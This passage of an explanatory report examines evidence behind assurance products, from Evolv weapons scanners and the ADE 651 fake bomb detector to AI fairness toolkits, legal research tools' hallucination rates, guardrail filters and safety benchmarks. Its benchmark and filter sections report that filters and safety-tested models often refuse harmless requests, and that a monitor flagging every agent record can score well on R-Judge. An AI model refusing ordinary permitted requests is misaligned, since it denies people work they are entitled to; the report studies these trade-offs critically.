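Ferguson supported the whole settlement but thought that letting some schools cancel their contracts was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. Under the law the FTC used, a court can stop present and future violations but can't order repayment for past ones, so no school could get back what it had already paid. Ferguson reasoned that cancellation was permissible because it only ended future fees. Another commissioner, Holyoak, dissented from the cancellation provision, arguing that it rewrote existing contracts.

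Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products and that the inquiry concerned old marketing materials, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. This is true only in the narrow sense that the FTC didn't call Evolv's Express scanner useless or order the company to stop selling it. The FTC did allege that the scanner had missed weapons in schools, but the case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

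### Who used the right to cancel

Only schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them. The settlement excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after 45 days of use. So the schools that could cancel were probably those that had tested the product least before paying.

Evolv (2025) announced that 65 customers qualified to cancel and five did. Those five accounted for 24 of the 237 scanners covered and about $445,000 a year in fees, or roughly $18,500 per scanner. Four other eligible customers bought a total of ten more scanners.

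Evolv presented the 92% who stayed as a sign of the product's value. They had used the scanners for well over a year by then, so they knew how often false alarms occurred, and most evidently found that tolerable. But the notice they received said only that the FTC considered some marketing claims misleading, and it gave no detection rates. A school that did nothing kept its contract. A district that removed its scanners would also have needed a replacement, and might have feared blame if someone then brought in a gun.

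Sales continued during the FTC's investigation, when Baltimore's city school system signed a four-year contract for $5.46 million. In the second quarter of 2026, Evolv added 70 customers in education, healthcare and other sectors, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

### A test with two reports

Evolv had an outside test to show buyers. In 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. A 25-page public report followed in 2022, and Evolv announced that the scanner had scored 2.84 out of 3. The company called NCS4 a "fully independent third party".

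There was also a private 52-page version, which the university released by mistake to IPVM, a publication that covers the security industry. In *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, which draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test, IPVM found that Evolv had paid for the testing, set the evaluation criteria and heavily edited the public report. Neither Evolv nor NCS4 had disclosed the payment. The FTC likewise alleged that Evolv helped design the test and worked with NCS4 to remove negative results.

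The longer report was much less favorable to the scanner, which found most guns but missed two very small handguns and detected only 58% of knives, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the knife result comes from just 24 walk-throughs with large knives. With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths. The tests also used only one sensitivity setting. Even so, a school that saw this result before buying would have known that knives could easily get through.

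The Intercept (2023) reported that Evolv said it had removed information from the public version of the test report for security reasons. Security may justify hiding which handguns the scanner misses, but it doesn't justify hiding who paid for the test. The testers had also recommended "full-transparency to potential customers".

Evolv lists more recent evaluations of Express by the Transportation Security Administration, a Department of Homeland Security laboratory (2025) and the National Safe Skies Alliance (2024), plus one it commissioned from Metrix NDT (2024). Buyers can see the Metrix report if they sign a confidentiality agreement, while the laboratory and the alliance release theirs only to "authorized entities". The public therefore can't tell whether Express passed. Evolv also acknowledges that there is no universal standard for weapons detection, so even a good result may be hard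 to compare with a rival's.

### The New York subway trial

New York City tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in 2024. Police made 2,749 scans, which set off 118 false alarms (4.3%) and found 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Police wouldn't say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that passengers are allowed to carry.

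The figures don't establish that the trial was "objectively a failure", as the Legal Aid Society called it. Even a perfect scanner would have found no guns if no passenger was carrying one. If the scanner does catch guns, finding none in 2,749 scans means that probably fewer than one passenger in 900 was carrying one (by the rule of three). Police reported no searches of people who passed without an alarm, so the trial didn't measure how many weapons the scanner missed.

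The false alarm rate was less than a fifth of Dorchester County's. Commuters may carry fewer binders and laptops than students, or police may have set the scanners to a lower sensitivity, which would also have made them miss more knives. Police did not publish the sensitivity setting or the number of officers at each scanner, so another city could learn little from the trial about whether to buy the scanners.

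### Cameras and Wi-Fi

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, which searches security camera video for guns. One evening in 2025, it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was eating crisps with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Eight police officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four boys. Someone had judged the alert to be mistaken and cancelled it more than ten minutes earlier, but the officers had not seen the cancellation.

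This account comes from a lawsuit by the boys, who are all Black, as reported by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. They are suing the school system, the police department and Omnilert's maker, among others. The school system is keeping the product, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

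By that account, the software made the first mistake and human review caught it. The boys were put in danger because the correction didn't reach the police. A more accurate detector would cause fewer such incidents, but a district that calls armed officers before anyone has checked an alert will eventually have another. At a walk-through scanner, a false alarm usually leads only to a search of the student's bag.

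Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, describes both the Baltimore County case and another district where an AI system identified six real firearms. Finding six guns is a serious benefit, but comparing the two districts would require knowing how many false alarms and missed guns each had.

Wi-AI, a weapons detector from the Carnegie Mellon University spinout CurvePoint, uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. Small sensors near a school's entrances measure how people and their belongings disturb the signals, and software looks for patterns that suggest a concealed weapon. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania agreed to help train Wi-AI, then switched it off in November 2026 because it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons.

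A Pennsylvania high school had hoped its AI weapons detector would be 95% accurate. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said in TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). CurvePoint's chief executive replied that the school, Hempfield, was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges". The 95% target was a poor one anyway, because overall accuracy means little when almost nobody carries a weapon.

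Still, Hempfield handled this purchase better than most. It tried the product on its own students before relying on it, kept its existing OpenGate walk-through scanners running, and will get its money back. That comes close to an acceptance test, in which a product must pass a trial on the buyer's own material before the buyer pays. In September, the district spent $121,000 from a federal grant to add OpenGate to its five elementary schools, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026). After two years with OpenGate, the district knew how often the scanners raised false alarms, but not necessarily how often they missed a weapon.

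### Why misses stay hidden

Shootings are so rare that most schools would have none in a given year with or without a scanner. When someone gets a weapon past the scanner, they usually keep it in a bag and take it home again. Schools notice false alarms every morning because they hold up the queue, but they generally discover a missed weapon only when someone uses it or a teacher happens to find it, as happened in Utica.

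This gives schools a reason to lower the scanner's sensitivity. Doing so brings immediate relief, while the additional weapons it misses go unnoticed, perhaps for years. After a stabbing, schools face pressure to raise the sensitivity. They make both changes without a measurement of how many weapons the scanner finds at the new setting.

It also makes customer satisfaction hard to interpret. The security director in Niagara Falls told Cera and Koppelman that the scanners were "a huge deterrent" and that the schools had had no major incident since installing them. A district whose scanners detected nothing could probably report the same. Text detectors are different because AI-written essays are common, so a teacher may suspect that a detector is missing some.

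### The case for scanners, and how to test it

Scanners do find real weapons. Besides Dorchester County's 123, Evolv's scanners found guns that students tried to bring into schools in Illinois and Kentucky in November 2024. Some districts report fewer weapons since installing them. In Alexandria, Virginia, weapons-related incidents fell by 71% during a pilot. In nearby Prince William County, the scanners detected no firearms in their first school year, and the number of other weapons, such as knives and box cutters, fell by 72%.

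Deterrence could explain those falls, and it can work even with a mediocre scanner as long as students believe it works. However, the number of weapons found would also fall if students had learned to get them past the scanner. One parent in Utah told KSL that "anything can get in" if students hold their backpacks lower. A district that buys scanners after an unusually bad year would probably see some improvement anyway. The reported figures include no comparison with similar schools that had no scanners.

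A school can measure misses by having staff carry weapons through in ordinary school bags, with the scanner at its everyday sensitivity. It should also record how many students without weapons the scanner stops. If 60 attempts produce no misses, the miss rate for those weapons is probably below 5%; if 300 produce none, it is probably below 1%. The safety director in Madera, California, had police officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable", and Rio Rancho's schools in New Mexico run regular accuracy tests. Both were satisfied, but neither gave Cera and Koppelman a detection rate. Publishing one overall rate for guns and another for knives would help other districts without telling an attacker which model to carry.

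To test deterrence, a large district could choose at random which schools get scanners first. It could then compare weapon injuries and students' anonymous reports of carrying weapons, since neither depends on what the scanners detect. Giving some schools ordinary metal detectors would show whether the more expensive scanners add anything. The trial could detect a change in how many students carry knives, but shootings are too rare for even a large district to measure an effect on them.

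## How well supported are products that promise to make AI systems themselves safe?

Products that promise to make AI systems fair, accurate or safe are harder to check than a weapons scanner, which a buyer can test by searching bags by hand. The most thorough independent test covers legal research tools, which in 2024 gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, although their sellers had advertised protection against such errors. The main outside review of fairness toolkits counted doubtful methods but didn't test any product. Researchers have tested filters that screen what a model reads or writes, but different filters often classify different content as unsafe.

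### Fairness and explanation toolkits

A fairness toolkit measures whether an AI system treats groups of people differently, and some also alter the system's data to reduce the difference. An explanation toolkit estimates which facts about a person most influenced a decision. Several of the best-known toolkits are free, but companies build them into products they sell and cite the results as evidence of fairness.

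In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed the toolkits and guidance that governments and international bodies publish or recommend. Of the more than 30 items they examined, 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool, which includes questionnaires and written guidance as well as software. Seven of the 18 (39%) mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised: SHAP and LIME, which are used to explain decisions, and a fairness measure based on an American hiring rule.

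VentureBeat reported that more than a third of the tools included "faulty fixes", which overstates the review's finding, because a tool was counted even if it only mentioned a criticised method. The US Government Accountability Office's framework was counted because it names AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit, as an example of guidance to consider. The Monetary Authority of Singapore was also counted, though one of its documents warns that explanation methods may introduce bias. Singapore's AI Verify software, however, runs SHAP, one of the criticised methods. The review shows that governments were passing on criticised methods, but not how often those methods gave a wrong answer.

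Six of the seven tools are on the list at least partly because of SHAP or LIME. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts the model used, and the winnings are its prediction. For a model of Californian house prices, SHAP might attribute +0.92 to local income and −0.22 to the age of the houses. LIME tries random variations on a case and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Because the variations are random, running LIME twice on the same case can produce different explanations, so a rejected loan applicant could get two different reasons for one decision.

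Kaye and Dixon also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the scores meant. Such methods may still help a developer find a bug, but they are much weaker evidence when a company uses them to assure a customer that it knows why its system made a decision.

### How a hiring rule became a fairness test

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that American agencies adopted in 1978 to enforce the law against discrimination in hiring. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If it hires 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 45% / 60% = 0.75. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but under the guidelines a smaller gap can sometimes count as adverse impact and a larger one sometimes doesn't. In 2023, the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity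 Commission called the rule "a check" that investigators use at the start.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how computer scientists turned this check into a general test. Disparate impact is the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. The four-fifths rule is only one part of that area of law, but computer scientists called the ratio itself "disparate impact" and built the 80% threshold into popular software. Buyers may not realise they are using the rule. Only one of the 18 tools in Kaye and Dixon's review names it, while four mention software packages that draw on it.

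The ratio does not account for the number of people it covers. If a small firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6 and the firm fails, though the gap could easily be due to chance. If a large firm hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84 and the firm passes, though chance could not plausibly explain a difference of 800 people.

Outside hiring, the result can also depend on which outcome the tester counts. Suppose a fraud detector clears 99% of benefit claims from one group and 95% from another. The ratio of the two clearance rates is 0.96, which passes easily. But the detector flags 1% of the first group's claims and 5% of the second's, so people in the second group are five times as likely to face an investigation.

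A system can also pass a fairness test for each race and each sex but fail it for some combination of the two, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. If a program selects 80% of the Black men and white women but 20% of the Black women and white men, the selection rate for each race and each sex is 50%. The ratio between races and the ratio between sexes are both 1, even though a white woman is four times as likely to be selected as a Black woman.

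The rule is still a reasonable warning sign in American hiring, where a lawyer or investigator can look into the details. Passing it is poor proof of fairness, because a program that picked applicants by lottery would pass in any large pool and still be useless for finding good workers. Kaye and Dixon cite a 2019 study of 18 companies selling automated hiring assessments, in which three explicitly mentioned the rule and several said they tested for and corrected bias. If a seller adjusts its software until the ratio reaches 0.8, a pass shows only that the adjustment worked. New York City's required bias audits of hiring software report the same kind of ratio.

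### An error rate for hospital notes

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. Such software can hallucinate, or produce false or misleading text. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

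At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). The state's investigation found that the error rates Pieces advertised were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had not misrepresented its error rate.

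The settlement, announced in September 2024, involved no payment. It requires clear and conspicuous disclosures about such figures, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Because the company settled without admitting anything, the settlement doesn't establish how often the software made serious errors.

A hospital could still have seen that the claim needed unusually strong evidence. A tester would have to check about 300,000 notes without finding a severe error to show, by the rule of three, that the rate is probably below 1 per 100,000. At one minute per note, that would take a clinician 5,000 hours. The hospital would also need to know whether the 100,000 refers to notes, sentences or something else, and who decides that an error is severe. Without those definitions, two companies could advertise the same rate for products that differ greatly in safety.

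### Legal research tools

Lawyers have faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, so sellers of legal software had good reason to advertise protection against this. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Both companies use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer from the documents found.

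In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested the claims. They assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could suspect them of keeping only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. They put the questions to three products between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader marked 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and agreed on 85%.

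An answer counted as a hallucination if it said something false or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no proper source. The last column leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
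| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains why it left so many questions unanswered. When it gave a complete answer, that answer was wrong or wrongly sourced almost half the time, although the fourth column makes it look as safe as Lexis+ AI. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, so retrieval probably reduced hallucinations, but it fell far short of eliminating them.

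LexisNexis could reply that it promised only that its linked citations would lead to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. That citation meets the company's promise, but it may be worse for a lawyer than an invented case. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find nothing, whereas they would have to read the real opinion to notice this error. Westlaw's tool made similar mistakes, several times reporting the opposite of what a court had decided.

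The questions were not a random sample of what lawyers ask, so the 17% error rate may not hold in everyday legal work. Trick questions don't explain the result, though, because accuracy was highest on questions with false premises. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. With 202 questions, the figure for Lexis+ AI has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

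These results describe the products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version soon after its product was tested, and a buyer today would need new figures. Getting them may require the seller's cooperation. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times and granted it only after they had released their first results. Law firms were already using the product by then.

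### Filters on what a model reads and writes

A filter, which sellers often call a guardrail, checks the messages going into or out of a language model and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A bank might use one to stop its customer-service chatbot from giving dangerous advice. Sellers claim the filter catches harmful text without blocking ordinary customers' messages, so a fair test has to measure both.

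*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compared AI companies' filtering services with small trained classifiers and with general language models used as filters. Some were very good at catching harmful text, but they often blocked harmless text too or slowed the chatbot down. A frequent mistake was rejecting an innocent request because it resembled a dangerous one. For example, a filter might block a programmer who asks how to kill a process, which means to stop a program.

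Harmful messages are rare in most businesses, so a filter has the same base-rate problem as a weapons scanner. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about eleven harmless messages for every harmful one. The bank may accept that, since a customer can rephrase a question, but a blocked message would be a poor basis for closing someone's account.

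*RealHarm* (2025) is more realistic than tests built on invented prompts. It ran ten moderation systems, some of them commercial, on conversations from real failures of AI products and on safe conversations. *Poly-Guard* (2025) also measures both missed harms and wrong blocks. It notes that many commercial filters, including those in Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, return a verdict without a confidence score. This makes it hard for buyers to choose a tolerable rate of wrong blocks and set the cut-off to match, as Jabarian and Imas recommend for text detectors.

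Filters also differ in what they are built to catch. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) tested three openly available guardrails on 257,210 sentences that had passed four other filters of the kind developers use to clean training data. One guardrail flagged 3,921 of the sentences as unsafe (1.5%) and another flagged 10,800 (4.2%). Politically sensitive topics made up 23% of what Qwen3Guard, one of the three, flagged. These counts don't show which filter was right, because that depends on whether the buyer wants to block political topics, and a school and a newspaper would decide that differently.

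These tests help a buyer compare filters. They measure performance on the researchers' examples, using the researchers' definition of harm, so they don't directly test sellers' advertised claims. A seller who used another definition could truthfully advertise a much better figure.

### A safety score that rewards guessing

AI companies also publish their models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) observes that these scores influence procurement guidelines, although few people check what the benchmarks measure.

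R-Judge, for example, asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and say which were unsafe, much as a filter would. The headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If *b* is the share of records that are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a monitor that flags every record gets an F1 score of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested 21 models and found that five scored lower than this, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records and still scored only 0.70. A buyer who relied on F1 could therefore choose a monitor that flags everything. Publishing the false positive rate alongside F1 would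 show that the monitor also flags safe records.

### When a safety score measures general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They took models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled them so that each test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that best separated the models. This sum, which they used as each model's capability score, captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models.

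They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The measure is Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four gives 0.8. The table shows some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that a higher number means a safer model.

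| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to make it break its rules | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user | −0.67 |
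| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university admission tests, are meant to measure the same skill and correlate at about 0.82. With only 26 models, correlations between roughly −0.39 and 0.39 could be due to chance, so the jailbreak and BBQ results are best read as showing no clear relationship with capability.

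If a company releases a larger model that scores ten points higher on TruthfulQA, a buyer should expect about that much improvement even if the company did no safety work. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety. The higher score may still reflect a real benefit, namely that the model repeats fewer misconceptions. But it doesn't show that the model is safer than others of similar ability, or that the overall risk has fallen. The WMDP results suggest that more capable models also know more that could help someone build a weapon.

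The way a benchmark is scored can create the correlation. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that reports 60% and gets 60% right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the first is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96 among chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

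### Objections and later results

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post summarising the paper, objected that the correlations might reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more safety work into them, so even a benchmark that measures safety well would show a correlation. The commenter added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. A co-author of the paper agreed that the correlations depend on the models and don't prove a causal link, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that will persist as models improve.

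The objection is sound, and it limits what a high correlation can prove. But the score alone is still poor evidence of safety work, because a buyer can't tell that work apart from general ability. Comparing models of similar capability would help, since one that scores much higher on TruthfulQA than the others has probably gained from something other than size.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to scores on other benchmarks with the same label, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the more capable models did worse. The main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

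Their clearest example is the accuracy score on BBQ, which is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may reason badly. Across models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A company could therefore improve its published bias score by training the model to reason better.

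Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests are an exception, because they don't simply track capability. But models that did well on them also tended to refuse more harmless requests, the same trade-off that filters face. Desai and colleagues also caution that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't mean the benchmarks are bad, since "bias" or "safety" may cover several unrelated things.

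Weak agreement between benchmarks makes it unsafe to rely on a single score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed test only single, isolated exchanges, while companies increasingly use models as agents that carry out long tasks. Wang and colleagues found that even three benchmarks built for agents ranked the same 18 models differently. Two of these benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other in the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across all 18 was 0.02.

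Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe, the worst result of any model. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so Llama may have looked safe partly because it wasn't capable enough to complete the tasks.

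## Why do buyers keep buying?

The two best-supported explanations for continued buying are that many institutions get assurance tools through contracts they already have, without really deciding to buy them, and that staff seldom find out when a tool is wrong. Fear of blame, imitation and a habit of checking for its own sake probably contribute, but the evidence for them is weaker. Some buyers also have good reasons, since some students do cheat or carry knives, and an imperfect tool can help staff decide where to look.

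### Quality that stays hidden after use

Buyers can't judge some products even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973) named these credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, contrasts them with clothes, which people can judge before buying, and wine, which they can judge after drinking it. Repairs are a common example of credence goods. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that if a garage replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. The driver therefore can't tell that the work was unnecessary. Customers keep worrying about this after they have paid, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006).

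A wrongly flagged essay is hard to recognise for a similar reason. The student denies using AI, as a guilty student might, or confesses because the penalty for confessing is lighter. In the first section's example, AI wrote 20% of a school's 10,000 essays, and the detector produced 1,800 correct flags and 80 wrong ones. A teacher who handled 20 of those flags would see about one wrong one, and would have no sure way to tell that student from guilty students who also deny using AI. With a much worse detector, the teacher would hear more denials but still wouldn't know how many were honest.

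Unlike a garage, which earns money from each unnecessary repair, a company that sells a detector for a fixed annual fee earns nothing extra from a wrong flag. Hidden quality therefore explains why buyers stay ignorant better than it explains how sellers behave.

With weapons scanners, only the misses stay hidden, and Utica raised its scanners' sensitivity only after a stabbing had revealed one.

But a buyer can uncover much of this hidden quality by testing the tool. A university can run an AI detector on essays written before ChatGPT, and a school can have staff carry a knife through its weapons scanner. Hidden quality explains why people learn so little from using a tool, but not why so few buyers test one.

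### A bomb detector that detected nothing

The ADE 651, a fake bomb detector with no AI in it, shows how long people can trust a product they can't judge. It was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna that was supposed to point towards explosives. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold more than 7,000 ADE devices to Iraq and other buyers for $2,500 to $30,000 each, though they cost under $50 to make. The judge, Hone (2013), sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison for fraud and said in *R -v- James McCormick* that the devices detected explosives no better than chance.

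By late 2009, Iraq had bought more than 1,500 of the devices. Police normally used them instead of searching vehicles by hand, according to Bend Bulletin's *Iraqis' bomb detectors seen as all but useless* (2009). Small, unconscious hand movements made the antenna swing, so it regularly pointed at something. If police then searched a car and found no bomb, defenders of the device could blame the operator, who was supposed to be rested and have a steady pulse. If the antenna didn't move, police let the car through without searching it.

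That October, bombers got almost two tonnes of explosives into the centre of Baghdad and killed 153 people. Major General Jihad al-Jabiri of Iraq's interior ministry still defended the device. DefenceTalk's *Iraq explosives detection gadget does not work* quotes him as saying, "Whether it's magic or scientific, what I care about is it detects bombs." A columnist in the Mail & Guardian asked how anyone would know whether it did. Skeptic's *Those Damn Magic Sticks* reports that Jabiri had put on a demonstration in which the antenna pointed at weapons, but the policeman holding it could see where they were.

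A fair test would have taken an afternoon. Someone hides explosives in one of four identical vans, and an operator who doesn't know which one tries to find them with the device. They repeat this ten times. Someone who only guessed would pick the right van all ten times in about one in a million such tests.

British police arrested McCormick in January 2010. Plait's *Iraq still embracing the magic* reports that Iraq's prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, had the devices tested but ordered police to keep using them. Hone accepted that checkpoints also had other detection equipment and that nobody could link the device to a particular death, but he concluded that it had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries.

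Unlike such fakes, the better text detectors work well on some kinds of text, as independent tests show, and weapons scanners do find guns. Honest belief may not explain all the Iraqi purchases either, since the ministry's inspector-general was investigating contracts the ministry had awarded without competing bids. But if soldiers and police could trust a device with no accuracy at all, users' satisfaction is very weak evidence that a tool works. That applies to the teacher with 20 flags and to the 92% of eligible customers who kept their Evolv scanners.

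### Tools that arrive with an existing contract

Many purchases include no step at which someone would test the tool. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that cities acquire most AI without a competitive tender. An employee may pay with a city purchasing card because the price is too low to require a review, or a company may donate the product. A city may also adopt a contract that another government negotiated, which officials call piggybacking. Sometimes a supplier adds AI to software the city already has.

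Formal reviews don't necessarily cover accuracy either. Cities usually ask whether software is secure, easy to use and compatible with their other systems, and tend to assume it does what its programmers intended. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the seller the risk that it would give residents wrong information. When sellers kept a system behind a paywall, cities had to sign a contract before they could try it.

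GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes similar problems in federal agencies. The auditors examined 13 purchases in detail. The disaster agency FEMA bought a planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. It then couldn't require the seller to test the tool after the purchase. Another agency bought maintenance software that came with a chatbot the agency had not asked for. FEMA also renewed its use of a company's software for assessing storm damage from aerial photographs, although FEMA staff knew the software had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. FEMA has since retired both the planning tool and the damage software.

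Buyers who do ask about accuracy may not understand the answer. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked sellers for performance figures but didn't know which figures were good enough. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had trouble getting access to technical experts. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* also describes agencies that lack the expertise to vet sellers' claims. The research behind it involved more than 50 public-sector practitioners, according to AI Magazine's *How the Procurement Sector Can Use AI to its Advantage*, and an Open Contracting Partnership official said agencies felt pressure to adopt AI.

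Turnitin's detector reached many universities in this way. At Cal State, most campuses that took the paid version did so only once the chancellor's office helped pay for it, which suggests they were happy to have a detector but would not spend much on one.

Existing contracts can't explain every purchase. Evolv's scanners are large, separate purchases, and Shaker Heights chose to buy GPTZero for 27 teachers. The interviews were with city and federal officials, and school districts may buy differently.

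### Protection against blame

A purchase can protect the buyer from blame even if the product doesn't work. In *The Blame Game*, Hood describes how officials avoid blame by how they present events, organise responsibilities and set procedures. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish avoiding blame in advance from managing it after something has gone wrong. A scanner at a school entrance could help a superintendent avoid blame in advance, because if a student later brought in a gun, the superintendent could point out that the district had bought a leading product.

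This motive fits scanners better than text detectors. After a shooting, parents will ask what the district did to prevent it. Hardly anyone blames a university for missing an AI-written essay, but a false accusation can get it sued, as happened to Adelphi. Individual teachers may have more to gain from text detectors than the university does, because they can attribute an accusation to the software instead of defending their own judgment.

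Fear of blame could also explain why buyers don't test. If a district found that its scanner missed four knives in ten and kept using it, a victim's lawyers could use that result against the district. A district that never tested its scanner could say it had relied on the seller.

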